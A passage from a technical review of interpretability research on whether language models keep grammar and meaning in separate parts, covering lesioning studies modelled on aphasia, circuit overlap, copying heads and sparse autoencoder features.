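Two studies come closer to testing both grammar and meaning by imitating aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammatical words, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on transcripts of Broca's patients and another on transcripts of Wernicke's patients. They ranked the model's parts by their contribution to each kind of training, then disabled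 the top 0.5 to 2%.

The experiments used two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is an ordinary transformer, in which every token passes through each entire feed-forward network. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them. In OLMo, the parts linked to the two kinds of aphasia mattered for much the same BLiMP phenomena, and disabling either set eventually lowered the score on a clinical language test to a similar level. In OLMoE, the two sets were more distinct, and disabling the Wernicke set lowered the score faster than disabling the other set. In both models, targeted damage was worse than random damage of the same size.

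The result for OLMoE suggests that a model's architecture affects how separable its functions are, but it is not a double dissociation. The clinical score combines fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a faster fall in the score doesn't show which ability failed. The evidence for which one failed consists of sample answers, such as OLMoE answering "How are you today?" with just "Yes" when its Broca experts were disabled. It is also doubtful that the parts a model uses to learn to imitate a patient are the same ones an undamaged model uses for grammar.

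Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, scored grammar and meaning separately. They damaged five models of about one billion parameters, one weight matrix in one layer at a time, by setting between a quarter and all of the matrix's weights to zero. The damaged models responded to 20 prompts, and Gemini checked the text for symptoms such as missing function words, invented words and unclear meaning. The full analysis covers 112,426 scored responses, and the main comparisons use the 44,527 left after removing duplicates.

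Damage to feed-forward networks led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention affected fluency more. The difference was reliable but small. The straight-line distance between the two sets of symptom frequencies was 3.7 percentage points, or 8 points when the researchers removed a matrix entirely.

Depth also failed to separate grammar from meaning. Missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the first layers, and several symptoms of impaired meaning also peaked in the first half of the model. Damage beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect on any symptom. In a model with seven billion parameters, disabling a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Redundancy in larger models may mask this kind of damage.

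The weak effect of late layers is surprising, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units for subject–verb agreement concentrated in the final layers. But the two tests differ in sensitivity, since a minimal pair can reveal a shift in probability too small to change a word in a written answer. Neither study points to the middle layers, where syntax is most often easiest to detect with probes.

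### How to find a circuit

Disabling a part can show that a model needs it for a task, but not which other parts the model needs. A circuit is meant to be a set of parts that is enough for the task. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. They were testing a distinction that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew in 2024 between formal competence, getting the form of language right, and functional competence, using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation.

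| Task | Kind | Example, with the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet → are |
| Gendered pronouns | Formal | The heroine went home because → she |
| Words like "ever" | Formal | The customer that the managers liked has → never (not "ever") |
| Word categories | Formal | Roses are a type of → flower |
| Plurals of invented words | Formal | One trult. Now there are two → trults |
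| Recipient of a gift | Functional | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave a bottle to → Bob |
| Contents of boxes | Functional | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the → apple |
| Colours of objects | Functional | A red puzzle and a purple cup. The cup is → purple |
| Later years | Functional | The war lasted from 1842 to 18 → 43 or above |
| Capitals | Functional | France, whose capital → Paris |

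"Formal" here covers word meaning as well as grammar. Knowing that roses are flowers counts as formal because it is part of the meaning of "rose". Even a perfect division between the two groups would therefore separate language from other kinds of thinking, not syntax from semantics.

Hanna and colleagues describe a model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward networks. Each component receives the sum of what all earlier components have added to the hidden vector, so every component connects to every later one. To find the connections that matter for subject–verb agreement, they pair a prompt like "The keys on the cabinet" with an altered prompt, "The key on the cabinet". The score *m* is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

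The question is how much *m* would change on the plural prompt if one connection carried its value from the singular prompt. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so the researchers estimate the change as

(**z**′ − **z**) · ∇*m*.

Here **z** is the sending component's output on the plural prompt, **z**′ is its output on the singular one, and the gradient ∇*m* is how quickly the score changes with the receiving component's input. For greater accuracy, they calculate the gradient at several points between the two prompts.

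They rank the connections by the size of this estimate and look for the smallest number of top-ranked connections that reproduces at least 85% of the model's performance. In this test, the connections in the circuit carry values from the plural prompt and all others carry values from the singular prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is

*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_altered) / (*m*_full − *m*_altered),

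where *m*_full is the whole model's score on the plural prompt and *m*_altered is its score on the singular prompt. If these are 0.8 and −0.7 and the circuit scores 0.6, then *F* = 1.3/1.5, or 0.87, and the circuit passes. Circuits are small. The one for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the one for the colours of objects contained 3%.

### Formal circuits share few connections

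If models had a distinct language network, formal circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with functional ones. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Circuits for similar tasks overlapped most. The overlap was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and it averaged 0.27 among the three tasks about gifts, boxes and colours.

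Differences in circuit size limit how high these overlap figures can be. Even if the agreement circuit lay entirely inside the colour circuit, their overlap would be only 0.71/3, or 0.24. But when the researchers measured how much of one circuit lies inside another, they found that the functional circuits did not contain the formal ones.

The functional tasks are worded in English, which could explain why their circuits overlap with the formal ones at all. To check this, the researchers added arithmetic problems and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average, about as much as those for the other functional tasks did. Much of the overlap comes from the feed-forward networks, since every circuit includes all of them. Excluding the connections common to all tasks shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median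 overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Running each circuit on the other tasks

A division looks more plausible when the researchers test how faithfully one task's circuit performs another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction, when the circuit and the task came from different groups. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. This cluster was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

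The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends on how much each one affects performance. Suppose circuits A, B and C have ten connections each, and A shares two with B and two others with C. Both overlaps are 2/18, or 0.11. If the two connections shared with B account for 30% of the performance on B's task, while those shared with C account for 1% on C's task, then A will do much better on B's task than on C's.

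Overlap can also be high when faithfulness is low, because information needs an unbroken path through the model. If A and B have ten connections each and share nine, but the one A lacks is B's only connection to the output, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, and the faithfulness is zero.

Hanna and colleagues defend cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of shared mechanisms because it reflects the importance of each connection, but they note that a circuit can score well by leaving out connections that work against the right answer. The effects are also small, with a typical formal circuit recovering only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task.

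This is also not a double dissociation. A formal circuit alone can't perform a functional task, but neither could most small parts of a model. A stronger test would be to disable a formal circuit and check whether the model can still perform functional tasks. This would be difficult because all the circuits share some connections, and the researchers would have to leave those intact while disabling only what is specific to the formal task.

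### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

Many attention heads help a model repeat earlier text. Suppose "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears a second time, a token-copying head finds the token that followed it before, "ax", and raises its probability. This works for any string, including nonsense, but it can't produce a translation, because a translation has different tokens.

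Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched for heads that copy whole words. They wrote prompts containing a random string, a word of several tokens, and the same string again, so that the model should repeat the word. In a second version, they changed the first half so that there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first version, at the token just before the word was due, and inserted it into the second. Then they measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token, which the model predicts one step later. A head that copies one token at a time should raise the probability of only the first token, so a rise for the second suggests that the head carries the whole word.

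They averaged this rise over 1,024 names and expressions to get each head's concept-copying score. For the token-copying score, they used random tokens and measured the rise for the next token. Few heads scored high on both. Concept-copying heads attend to the end of the word, while token-copying heads attend to the next token.

To test what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words followed by a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, with the last entry missing. They ran 1,024 prompts for each task and replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with their averages over ordinary documents, which is less disruptive than setting them to zero. The results for Llama-2-7b follow.

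| Heads disabled | Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Copying random tokens | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-copying | Accuracy drops | No effect | Stays high |
| Token-copying | No effect | Fails | Stays high |

This is a double dissociation in what the model produces rather than in what a classifier can recover. The gap between translating and copying random tokens was widest with 80 of the model's 1,024 heads disabled. The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it has two ways to copy them.

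With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase text it was supposed to repeat. It turned "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" into "I have caught myself many times borrowing". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short program in a more compact, equivalent form.

The pattern is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept-copying heads also made it harder to copy random tokens, and in Pythia-6.9b, disabling token-copying heads also harmed translation. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two routes may still be partly fused. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, as expected if a token-copying head can copy the whole word.

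Training can also weaken the literal copying route. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that models trained with a method that discourages such copying were 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens. A stricter version, which masked 52.5% of the training tokens, lowered accuracy by 89%, but it also removed useful training signal unrelated to copying.

### Word form is not syntax

These heads separate a text's exact wording, rather than its grammar, from its meaning. A string of random tokens has exact wording but no grammar. Without its token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b still wrote paraphrases in grammatical English with their own word order, so it did not need those heads to build a sentence.

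To translate, a model needs information about both which word to translate and which language to use. In Llama-2-7b, the concept-copying heads carried the word's meaning but not the target language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads while the model was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the first word.

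Another group, called function vector heads, helps the model identify the task. Disabling them also harms translation, so the ablation results alone could not show which group carries meaning. Inserting their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model give the same word in English instead of Russian. This switch did not work for every language pair.

The weights of the copying heads can also pick out subspaces of the hidden vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used them to transform Llama-2-7b's vectors before doing word arithmetic, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. With the concept-copying heads, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The token-copying heads allowed calculations such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Because "-ing" is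 part of a word's spelling and also marks its grammar, the token subspace may contain some grammar, though only the part visible in a word's form.

### Comparing units, circuits and heads

The three approaches give different answers partly because they start from different contrasts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compare correct sentences with incorrect ones, so they find units that respond to errors. This comparison would not pick out a unit that encodes a plural subject equally well in "The keys are" and "The keys is". Hanna and colleagues compare "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", both grammatical, so their circuit should include such a unit. The copying experiments compare a word the model has already seen with one it hasn't, so they detect memory for words rather than the rules for combining them.

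How much the circuits overlap also depends on the size of their parts. Every feed-forward network belonged to the circuit for every task, but circuits made of individual neurons generally overlapped little. A feed-forward network can therefore serve both grammar and meaning, but with different neurons. Other researchers have built circuits for subject–verb agreement from SAE features, which are even finer units than neurons.

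Researchers could combine existing methods to test directly whether grammar and meaning depend on separate parts of a model. They could disable the concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and measure its accuracy on BLiMP, then disable its agreement units and measure how well it translates. If each kind of damage harmed only one ability, the model would have separate parts for agreement and word meaning. If both kinds harmed both abilities, grammar and meaning could still lie along different directions through the same units. The partial separation that Acevedo and colleagues found in sentence vectors would suggest this.

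## What sparse autoencoder features respond to

If grammar and meaning lie along different directions through the same units, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may find them. Many of its features respond to single words, some to grammatical roles such as subject or object, and some to combinations of grammar and meaning.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns a hidden vector **h** into a much longer list of numbers **f**, one for each feature, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, write the steps as

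**f** = ReLU(**W**_enc(**h** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc)

**ĥ** = **W**_dec **f** + **b**_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either inactive or has a positive value. Each column of **W**_dec is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt vector **ĥ** is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value, plus the constant **b**_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

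|**h** − **ĥ**|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy each unit into its own feature. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest values for each vector. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses *k* = 32.

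The sparsity penalty can favour mixed features even when grammar and meaning are independent. In the first section's two-unit vector (*n* + *t*, *n* − *t*), a plural sentence about finance is (2, 0). An SAE could learn four pure features of length 1, for plural, singular, finance and sport. It would reconstruct (2, 0) from "plural" and "finance", each with the value √2, for a total penalty of 2.83λ. Or it could learn four mixed features, including "plural and finance" with the direction (1, 0). That feature alone reconstructs the vector with the value 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Both sets of features reconstruct every sentence perfectly, but the mixed set has the lower loss.

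The more topics there are, the more features an autoencoder saves by using pure features instead of mixed ones. Covering two grammatical numbers (singular and plural) and 1,000 topics takes 1,002 pure features, one for each number and each topic, or 2,000 mixed features, one for each combination. A short list of features therefore favours pure ones, but mixed features can fit as the list gets longer.

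### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature a direction but no label. To label a feature, Hanna and Mueller looked at the passages in a large text collection where its values were highest and described what those passages had in common. One feature was active only on the word "the", and another mainly on object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases.

Researchers can also have a language model describe features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard procedure in which a language model reads some of the passages that activate a feature and proposes a description. The description scores well if it correctly predicts which new passages activate the feature. However, Hanna and Mueller found that language models label syntactic features poorly.

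Like the deception probe that detects negations, a feature labelled "deception" may respond to something other than deception. Researchers can reduce the guesswork in labelling by starting from a category that linguists have already annotated and looking for features that match it.

### Word classes in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, did this for 17 word classes. They ran 14,353 annotated English sentences through Llama-3-8B and encoded the vectors from layer 30, near the top of the model, with an SAE of 131,072 features. For each class, they trained a linear classifier to separate its words from all others and ranked the features by their weight in the classifier. They then took features from the top of the ranking until 95% of the words in the class activated at least one of them.

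Every word class required more than one feature. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" required about 4, nouns 34 and adjectives about 81. Together, the classes use 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one class. These 498 features are enough to classify words almost as well as the full list.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.88 |
| The 498 selected features | 0.87 |
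| The same number of other features, chosen at random | 0.24 |
| The raw hidden vector at layer 30 | 0.92 |
| The input embedding (layer 0) | 0.88 |
| All SAE features, with a random class for each word | 0.54 |

Each group responds reliably to words of its own class, but other groups often respond to those words too. Bondielli and colleagues measure the distinctiveness of a class by dividing how often its own group is active on its words by the sum of these frequencies for all 17 groups. The score is 1 if no other group is ever active and 1/17, or 0.06, if all groups are active equally often. The average was 0.27. Nouns scored 0.34, and their own group was active on 95% of them, so the frequencies for all groups add up to 0.95/0.34, or 2.8. On average, a noun therefore activates nearly two of the other 16 groups as well as its own. The measure is strict on large groups, because a single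 active feature out of 81 is enough to count the adjective group as active.

A classifier given only a token's input embedding is as accurate as one given the SAE features. The input embedding is the token's vector before any layer has added to it, so "drink" has the same embedding in "to drink" and "the drink", and the classifier can't use the rest of the sentence. It still does well because most English words nearly always belong to the same class. The accuracy of 0.88 is therefore no evidence that SAE features reflect how a word functions in its sentence. A classifier given the raw vector at layer 30 does better by four points, presumably because that vector includes some information from context, but the SAE features don't retain this advantage.

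The random labels are a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed to check for memorised words. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.54, and Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role. But the control only shows that the classifier does more than memorise an arbitrary list. Words of the same class may have similar embeddings, which a classifier could use without any information about context. To test whether it uses context, one would need to score only words whose class varies, such as "drink", "by" and "after". The published overlaps suggest that such words are difficult to classify, since features selected for nouns and verbs tend to be active on both uses of words like "drink".

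Bondielli and colleagues attribute the differences in group size mainly to vocabulary. A class with a handful of fixed forms needs only a few features, one for each form, and none of them has to represent the whole class. The groups also contain features that respond to position. For example, some features that seemed to mark the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence responded to the number instead when the researchers put "1." in front. The groups were about the same size at layers 2 and 15. The researchers did not test whether the model uses these features when it generates text.

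### Sentences with and without a phenomenon

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, covered far more of language and included interventions. They chose 145 phenomena in English and Chinese from morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics, and pragmatics (the use of language in context, such as politeness). For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and minimally edited each one to make a counterfactual without it, for instance replacing "is eaten" with "eats" to remove the passive. They then compared the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B on the two versions at all 32 layers.

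Their score for how well a feature represents a phenomenon is the harmonic mean of two probabilities, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability that the feature is on in the original, given that it is off in the counterfactual. Necessity is the probability that it is off in the counterfactual, given that it is on in the original. Suppose a feature is on in 40 of the 50 originals and off in 45 of the counterfactuals, and that 36 pairs show both. Its sufficiency is 36/45, or 0.8, and its necessity is 36/40, or 0.9. Its score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.85.

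For the selected features in English, the score averaged 0.82 for syntactic phenomena and 0.78 for semantic ones, so both kinds seem about equally well represented. But the edits also change words. For example, the researchers removed the simile from "Her eyes shine like stars" by shortening it to "Her eyes shine". A feature that responds to the word "like" would get a perfect score on such pairs without representing comparison. The researchers used a language model to check for spurious features, but the model was given only the same kind of sentences.

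To find where in the model each phenomenon is most prominent, Jing and colleagues ran 50 more English sentences and listed the ten most active phenomena for each range of layers. Word forms and basic syntax dominated layers 0 to 2, complex syntax layers 3 to 8, pragmatics layers 9 to 16, and figurative or implied meaning the layers above. This order resembles the old pipeline, but the stages overlap. Pronoun reference is already on the list for layers 0 to 2, and metaphor is on the lists for both layers 3 to 8 and the top layers. Phenomena outside the top ten may also still be present. Word class, for example, was about as easy to recover at every layer in the study by Bondielli and colleagues.

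To score how well a feature controls a phenomenon, the researchers set the feature to 10 to strengthen the phenomenon or to 0 to remove it, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the model's text. If strengthening succeeds with probability *p*, and with probability *q* for random features, its effect is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If removal succeeds with probability *p*′, and with probability *q*′ for random features, its effect is (*p*′ − *q*′)/*p*′. The score is the harmonic mean of the two effects, with a penalty if either is negative. The table gives the success rates, with those of random features in brackets.

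| Phenomenon | Area | Layer | Strengthening | Removal | Score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | Morphology | 8 | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | Syntax | 18 | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) | 22.9 |
| Causality | Semantics | 22 | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) | 12.0 |
| Simile | Semantics | 26 | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) | 6.9 |
| Politeness | Pragmatics | 31 | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) | 46.9 |

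One syntactic phenomenon and two semantic ones are too few to show whether grammar is easier to steer than meaning. Their features also come from different layers, so any effect of depth would look like a difference between grammar and meaning. The difference of four percentage points for removing causality is two runs out of the 50 in each condition. Human readers could not easily notice the effect of changing one feature, and changing up to four related features in the same layer helped little. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features compensate when one is missing.

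### Choosing between two readings of a sentence

Interventions work better when researchers select features for their effect on a specific prediction. Hanna and Mueller studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. Readers who see "After the politician signed the bill" usually take "the bill" as the object of "signed" and expect a comma. If the next word is "was", "the bill" must instead be the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller measured the model's preferred reading as *m*, the probability of a comma minus the probability of "was". They then scored each feature by how much setting it to zero would change *m*, which they estimated with gradients, as in the search for circuits.

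They labelled all the high-scoring features in Pythia-70m, a model with only six layers. There were 65 for sentences like this one and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" may be the object of "knew" or the subject of a further clause. Most of the features detected a single word, and these were in the embeddings or the first two layers. The upper layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. Features for both readings were active on the same ambiguous sentences, so the model apparently represents both readings at once.

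Hanna and Mueller then set the subject features to 2 and the object features to 0 at "bill", and adjusted the features for the end of the clause to match. This made the model assign "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite change made it favour the object reading of "the song". Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. This is good evidence that Pythia-70m uses features that represent grammatical roles, not just particular words. However, the labelled features are not the whole mechanism. Their faithfulness was 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

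The structural features had little influence on answers to questions about what a sentence means. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered 71 to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the sentence type. The features behind its answers overlapped by at most 0.2% with those behind its next-word predictions, and changing the subject and object features hardly affected its accuracy. Many of the features that influenced its answers promoted "Yes" and were active on phrases like "Of course". Gemma may represent who did what in other features that the scoring missed, but a feature that controls the grammar of the next word doesn't necessarily control what the model says about the sentence.

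### Searching for features that detect errors

A model that prefers grammatical sentences might have features that respond to grammatical violations and make the sentence less probable. Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for such features in six models from the GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen families in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They used BLiMP's minimal pairs to select the features whose average value was most elevated on the ungrammatical sentences, then set those features to zero.

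Features counted as error detectors only if ablating them made ungrammatical sentences more probable, left grammatical ones almost unchanged, and favoured the ungrammatical ones overall. The ablation usually met the first condition but seldom met all three at the same layer. GPT-2 met all three for two of BLiMP's 13 phenomena, each Qwen model for one, and the Gemma models for none. Only one of these results, in GPT-2, was statistically significant. No features detected errors across all phenomena, and the earlier study of agreement found no unit that did so either.

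For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, ablating the features made the ungrammatical sentences about 30% more probable on average, but it also made the grammatical ones about 26% more probable. The features evidently affected the probability of both versions instead of marking the error. Removing an unwanted feature from a model carries the same risk of side effects.

The test was stricter than its description, though. Hardy and Padó describe the third condition as a larger effect on ungrammatical sentences, but their formula compares the probabilities of ungrammatical and grammatical sentences after the ablation, without subtracting the original difference. For agreement between determiners and nouns, ablation raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences by about 20% and of grammatical sentences by about 5%. This still failed the third condition, because the ablated model gave the grammatical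 sentences higher probability. Their data are therefore consistent with features that respond partly to errors, but not with a general feature that responds only to errors.

### Grammatical features shared across languages

A feature that responds to the plural in several languages must be detecting more than an ending such as the English "-s". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using annotated text in 23 languages. They trained probes on the middle layer, one for each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, in each language. Then they identified the 32 SAE features with the most influence on each probe.

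Languages shared up to half of these features for the same property. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Zeroing the features shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, and zeroing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. Brinkmann and colleagues also used such features to change number, gender and tense in translations, which is stronger evidence because it tests the model's output instead of a probe.

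Spelling alone can't explain features that are shared across languages, but meaning still could. The plural usually means more than one thing, and the past tense usually refers to an earlier time, so a feature for either could represent meaning that translations share. Gender is a better test of pure grammar because the gender of most nouns for objects has little to do with what they mean, though a gender feature could still partly reflect words for men and women. Other features combine grammatical properties. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% between different properties. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this overlap to forms such as French "il", which mark both at once.

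*LinguaLens* seems to contradict these findings, because its features for semantic and pragmatic phenomena overlapped more between English and Chinese than its features for morphology and syntax did. However, Jing and colleagues compared only two languages, whose grammars differ greatly, and only two of their 24 matched phenomena concerned word forms. A model can share gender features among languages that have gender but share few morphological features between English and Chinese, which have little morphology in common.

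### Plural people and plural objects

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number from the noun to the verb. They used pairs of prompts such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park", and measured the model's preference for singular over plural verb forms across 367 verbs. To test a feature, they replaced its value in one prompt with its value in the other and calculated how much of the difference in preference this removed.

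They found many features for the plural but almost none for the singular. In Gemma-2-2b, swapping the most important feature on one set of sentences moved plural prompts 56% of the way towards the singular, but moved singular prompts only 26% of the way towards the plural. Pythia-70m had a similar asymmetry. The researchers conclude that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as linguists have proposed for many human languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the plural worked better than removing it, although nearly all its number features also marked the plural.

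In Pythia-70m, different features for plural nouns respond to different meanings. One is strongest on words for people and groups, such as "children", "workers" and "companies". Another is strongest on words for objects, such as "lamps", "trucks" and "screws", and a third on words connected with art, learning and religion, such as "poems", "teachers" and "churches". All three promote plural verbs. English verbs agree with people and objects in the same way, so agreement doesn't require these distinctions. These features resemble "plural and finance" in the worked example.

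The division may exist in the model, or the SAE may have created it. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features unnecessarily, because several pairs of features had almost identical effects on everything downstream. The effects of the eight main noun features in Pythia-70m also add up to about 3.6 times the difference they are meant to explain, so these effects must overlap heavily. The larger models had fewer features for grammatical number, with one dominant feature in each model, even though their SAEs had longer lists of features. The length of the list alone therefore doesn't determine how finely an SAE divides the plural.

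They also found that one feature in Pythia-70m reliably produced plural verbs when they forced it to a high value after phrases like "The dogs that the cat sees". Without intervention, the feature's value there followed the number of the noun inside the clause, "cat", rather than that of "dogs", the noun the verb had to agree with. Steering experiments show what a feature can do when forced to a new value, but researchers also need to check that it varies in the right way in ordinary text.

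### Do different training runs find the same features?

If the features are parts of the model, a second SAE trained on it should find them again. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. In their own study, Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million.

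They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. A feature counts as recovered if both methods give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of recovered features was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28% to 47%. But even the SAEs trained on the least data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another run would yield the same features.

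The recovery rates may be higher than fully independent runs would give. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the matching features have the same position in both SAEs' lists, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random values. The best match of the three is a grammatical feature that responds to comparative words followed by "than". A weaker match pairs a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical notation and code. These pairs are only illustrations, and nobody has measured whether grammatical features are generally more reproducible than semantic ones.

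An SAE may capture real structure even if its features change between runs. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gleb Gerasimov and others found that these unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction, and that they lie in subspaces that recur across runs. Two runs might divide the same plural subspace differently, one separating people from objects and the other separating common words from rare ones. The subspace would then be a better candidate for a part of the model than any single feature in it. This would also explain why a category is spread over many features and why ablating one of them often has little effect.

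### Surface patterns in the model and in the method

Features can also follow surface form in ways unrelated to grammar. The small exploratory study *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compared texts on the same topic in different forms, such as a calculation in symbols and in words. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the features that specialised in one version were mostly different from those that specialised in the other. But the full lists of feature values were more similar for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics. The study uses "syntax" to mean notation or choice of language, so it provides no evidence about grammar. It does suggest that the overall pattern of feature values can reflect meaning even when the most distinctive features follow form.

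Part of this bias probably comes from the method. The reconstruction error gives the most weight to whatever accounts for most of the variation in the hidden vectors. Shen and colleagues found that in BERT, the word itself accounts for more of this variation than its grammatical description does. Researchers also often select features using pairs of sentences that differ in a word, which favours features for that word.

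Solinsky and Pakhomov provide more direct evidence. They trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m whose weights were still random, so the model had learned no grammar or meaning. These SAEs still explained about as much of the variation in the model's vectors as SAEs for the trained model did, mostly 80 to 90%. The researchers calculate that an SAE could explain at most about 6% of the variation in purely random vectors. The difference must come from regularities in the text, such as how often each token occurs, which affect the vectors even in an untrained model. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors well by exploiting patterns of words, whether or not the model has learned anything about those patterns.

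But the method can't explain everything. In Pythia-70m, the same kind of SAE found mostly word detectors in the lowest layers and features for subjects and objects further up, so that difference must come from the model. In an example from Jing and colleagues, a pronoun referring to an apple activated a feature for "apple" at layer 15, but not at layer 6. The pronoun looks nothing like "apple", so the feature must have responded to what the pronoun stood for. This is only one example, but it shows that a standard SAE can pick up meaning that is not visible in the word.

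The model evidently contains information about both grammar and meaning, and the SAE's training objective influences how many features go to each. A standard SAE processes each token separately, and its loss does not distinguish properties that change from word to word, like word class, from those that persist through a passage, like topic. Researchers can measure how much of the bias comes from the method by keeping the model and its hidden vectors the same and changing only the loss, as the temporal SAE does by taking neighbouring tokens into account.

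## Training a sparse autoencoder to keep meaning apart from grammar

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced the temporal SAE in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) because ordinary SAEs often found features for patterns such as "The" at the start of a sentence instead of topics or intentions. They assume that what a text is about changes slowly from token to token, while its grammar changes quickly. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a feature for plant biology could stay active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should be active only at "plants". If this assumption is true, an SAE can use how fast each feature changes to separate meaning from grammar without labels.

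### Slow and fast change in hidden vectors

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman had tested a similar idea on BERT in *Language Through a Prism* (2020). They split each unit's values across the tokens of a text into cosine waves. The slowest waves take hundreds of tokens to complete a cycle and the fastest take one or two. They rebuilt the hidden vectors from one range of waves at a time and trained probes on them. The probes recovered word class best from the fastest waves and topic best from the slowest. They recovered speech acts, such as apologising, best from waves with cycles of 8 to 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence.

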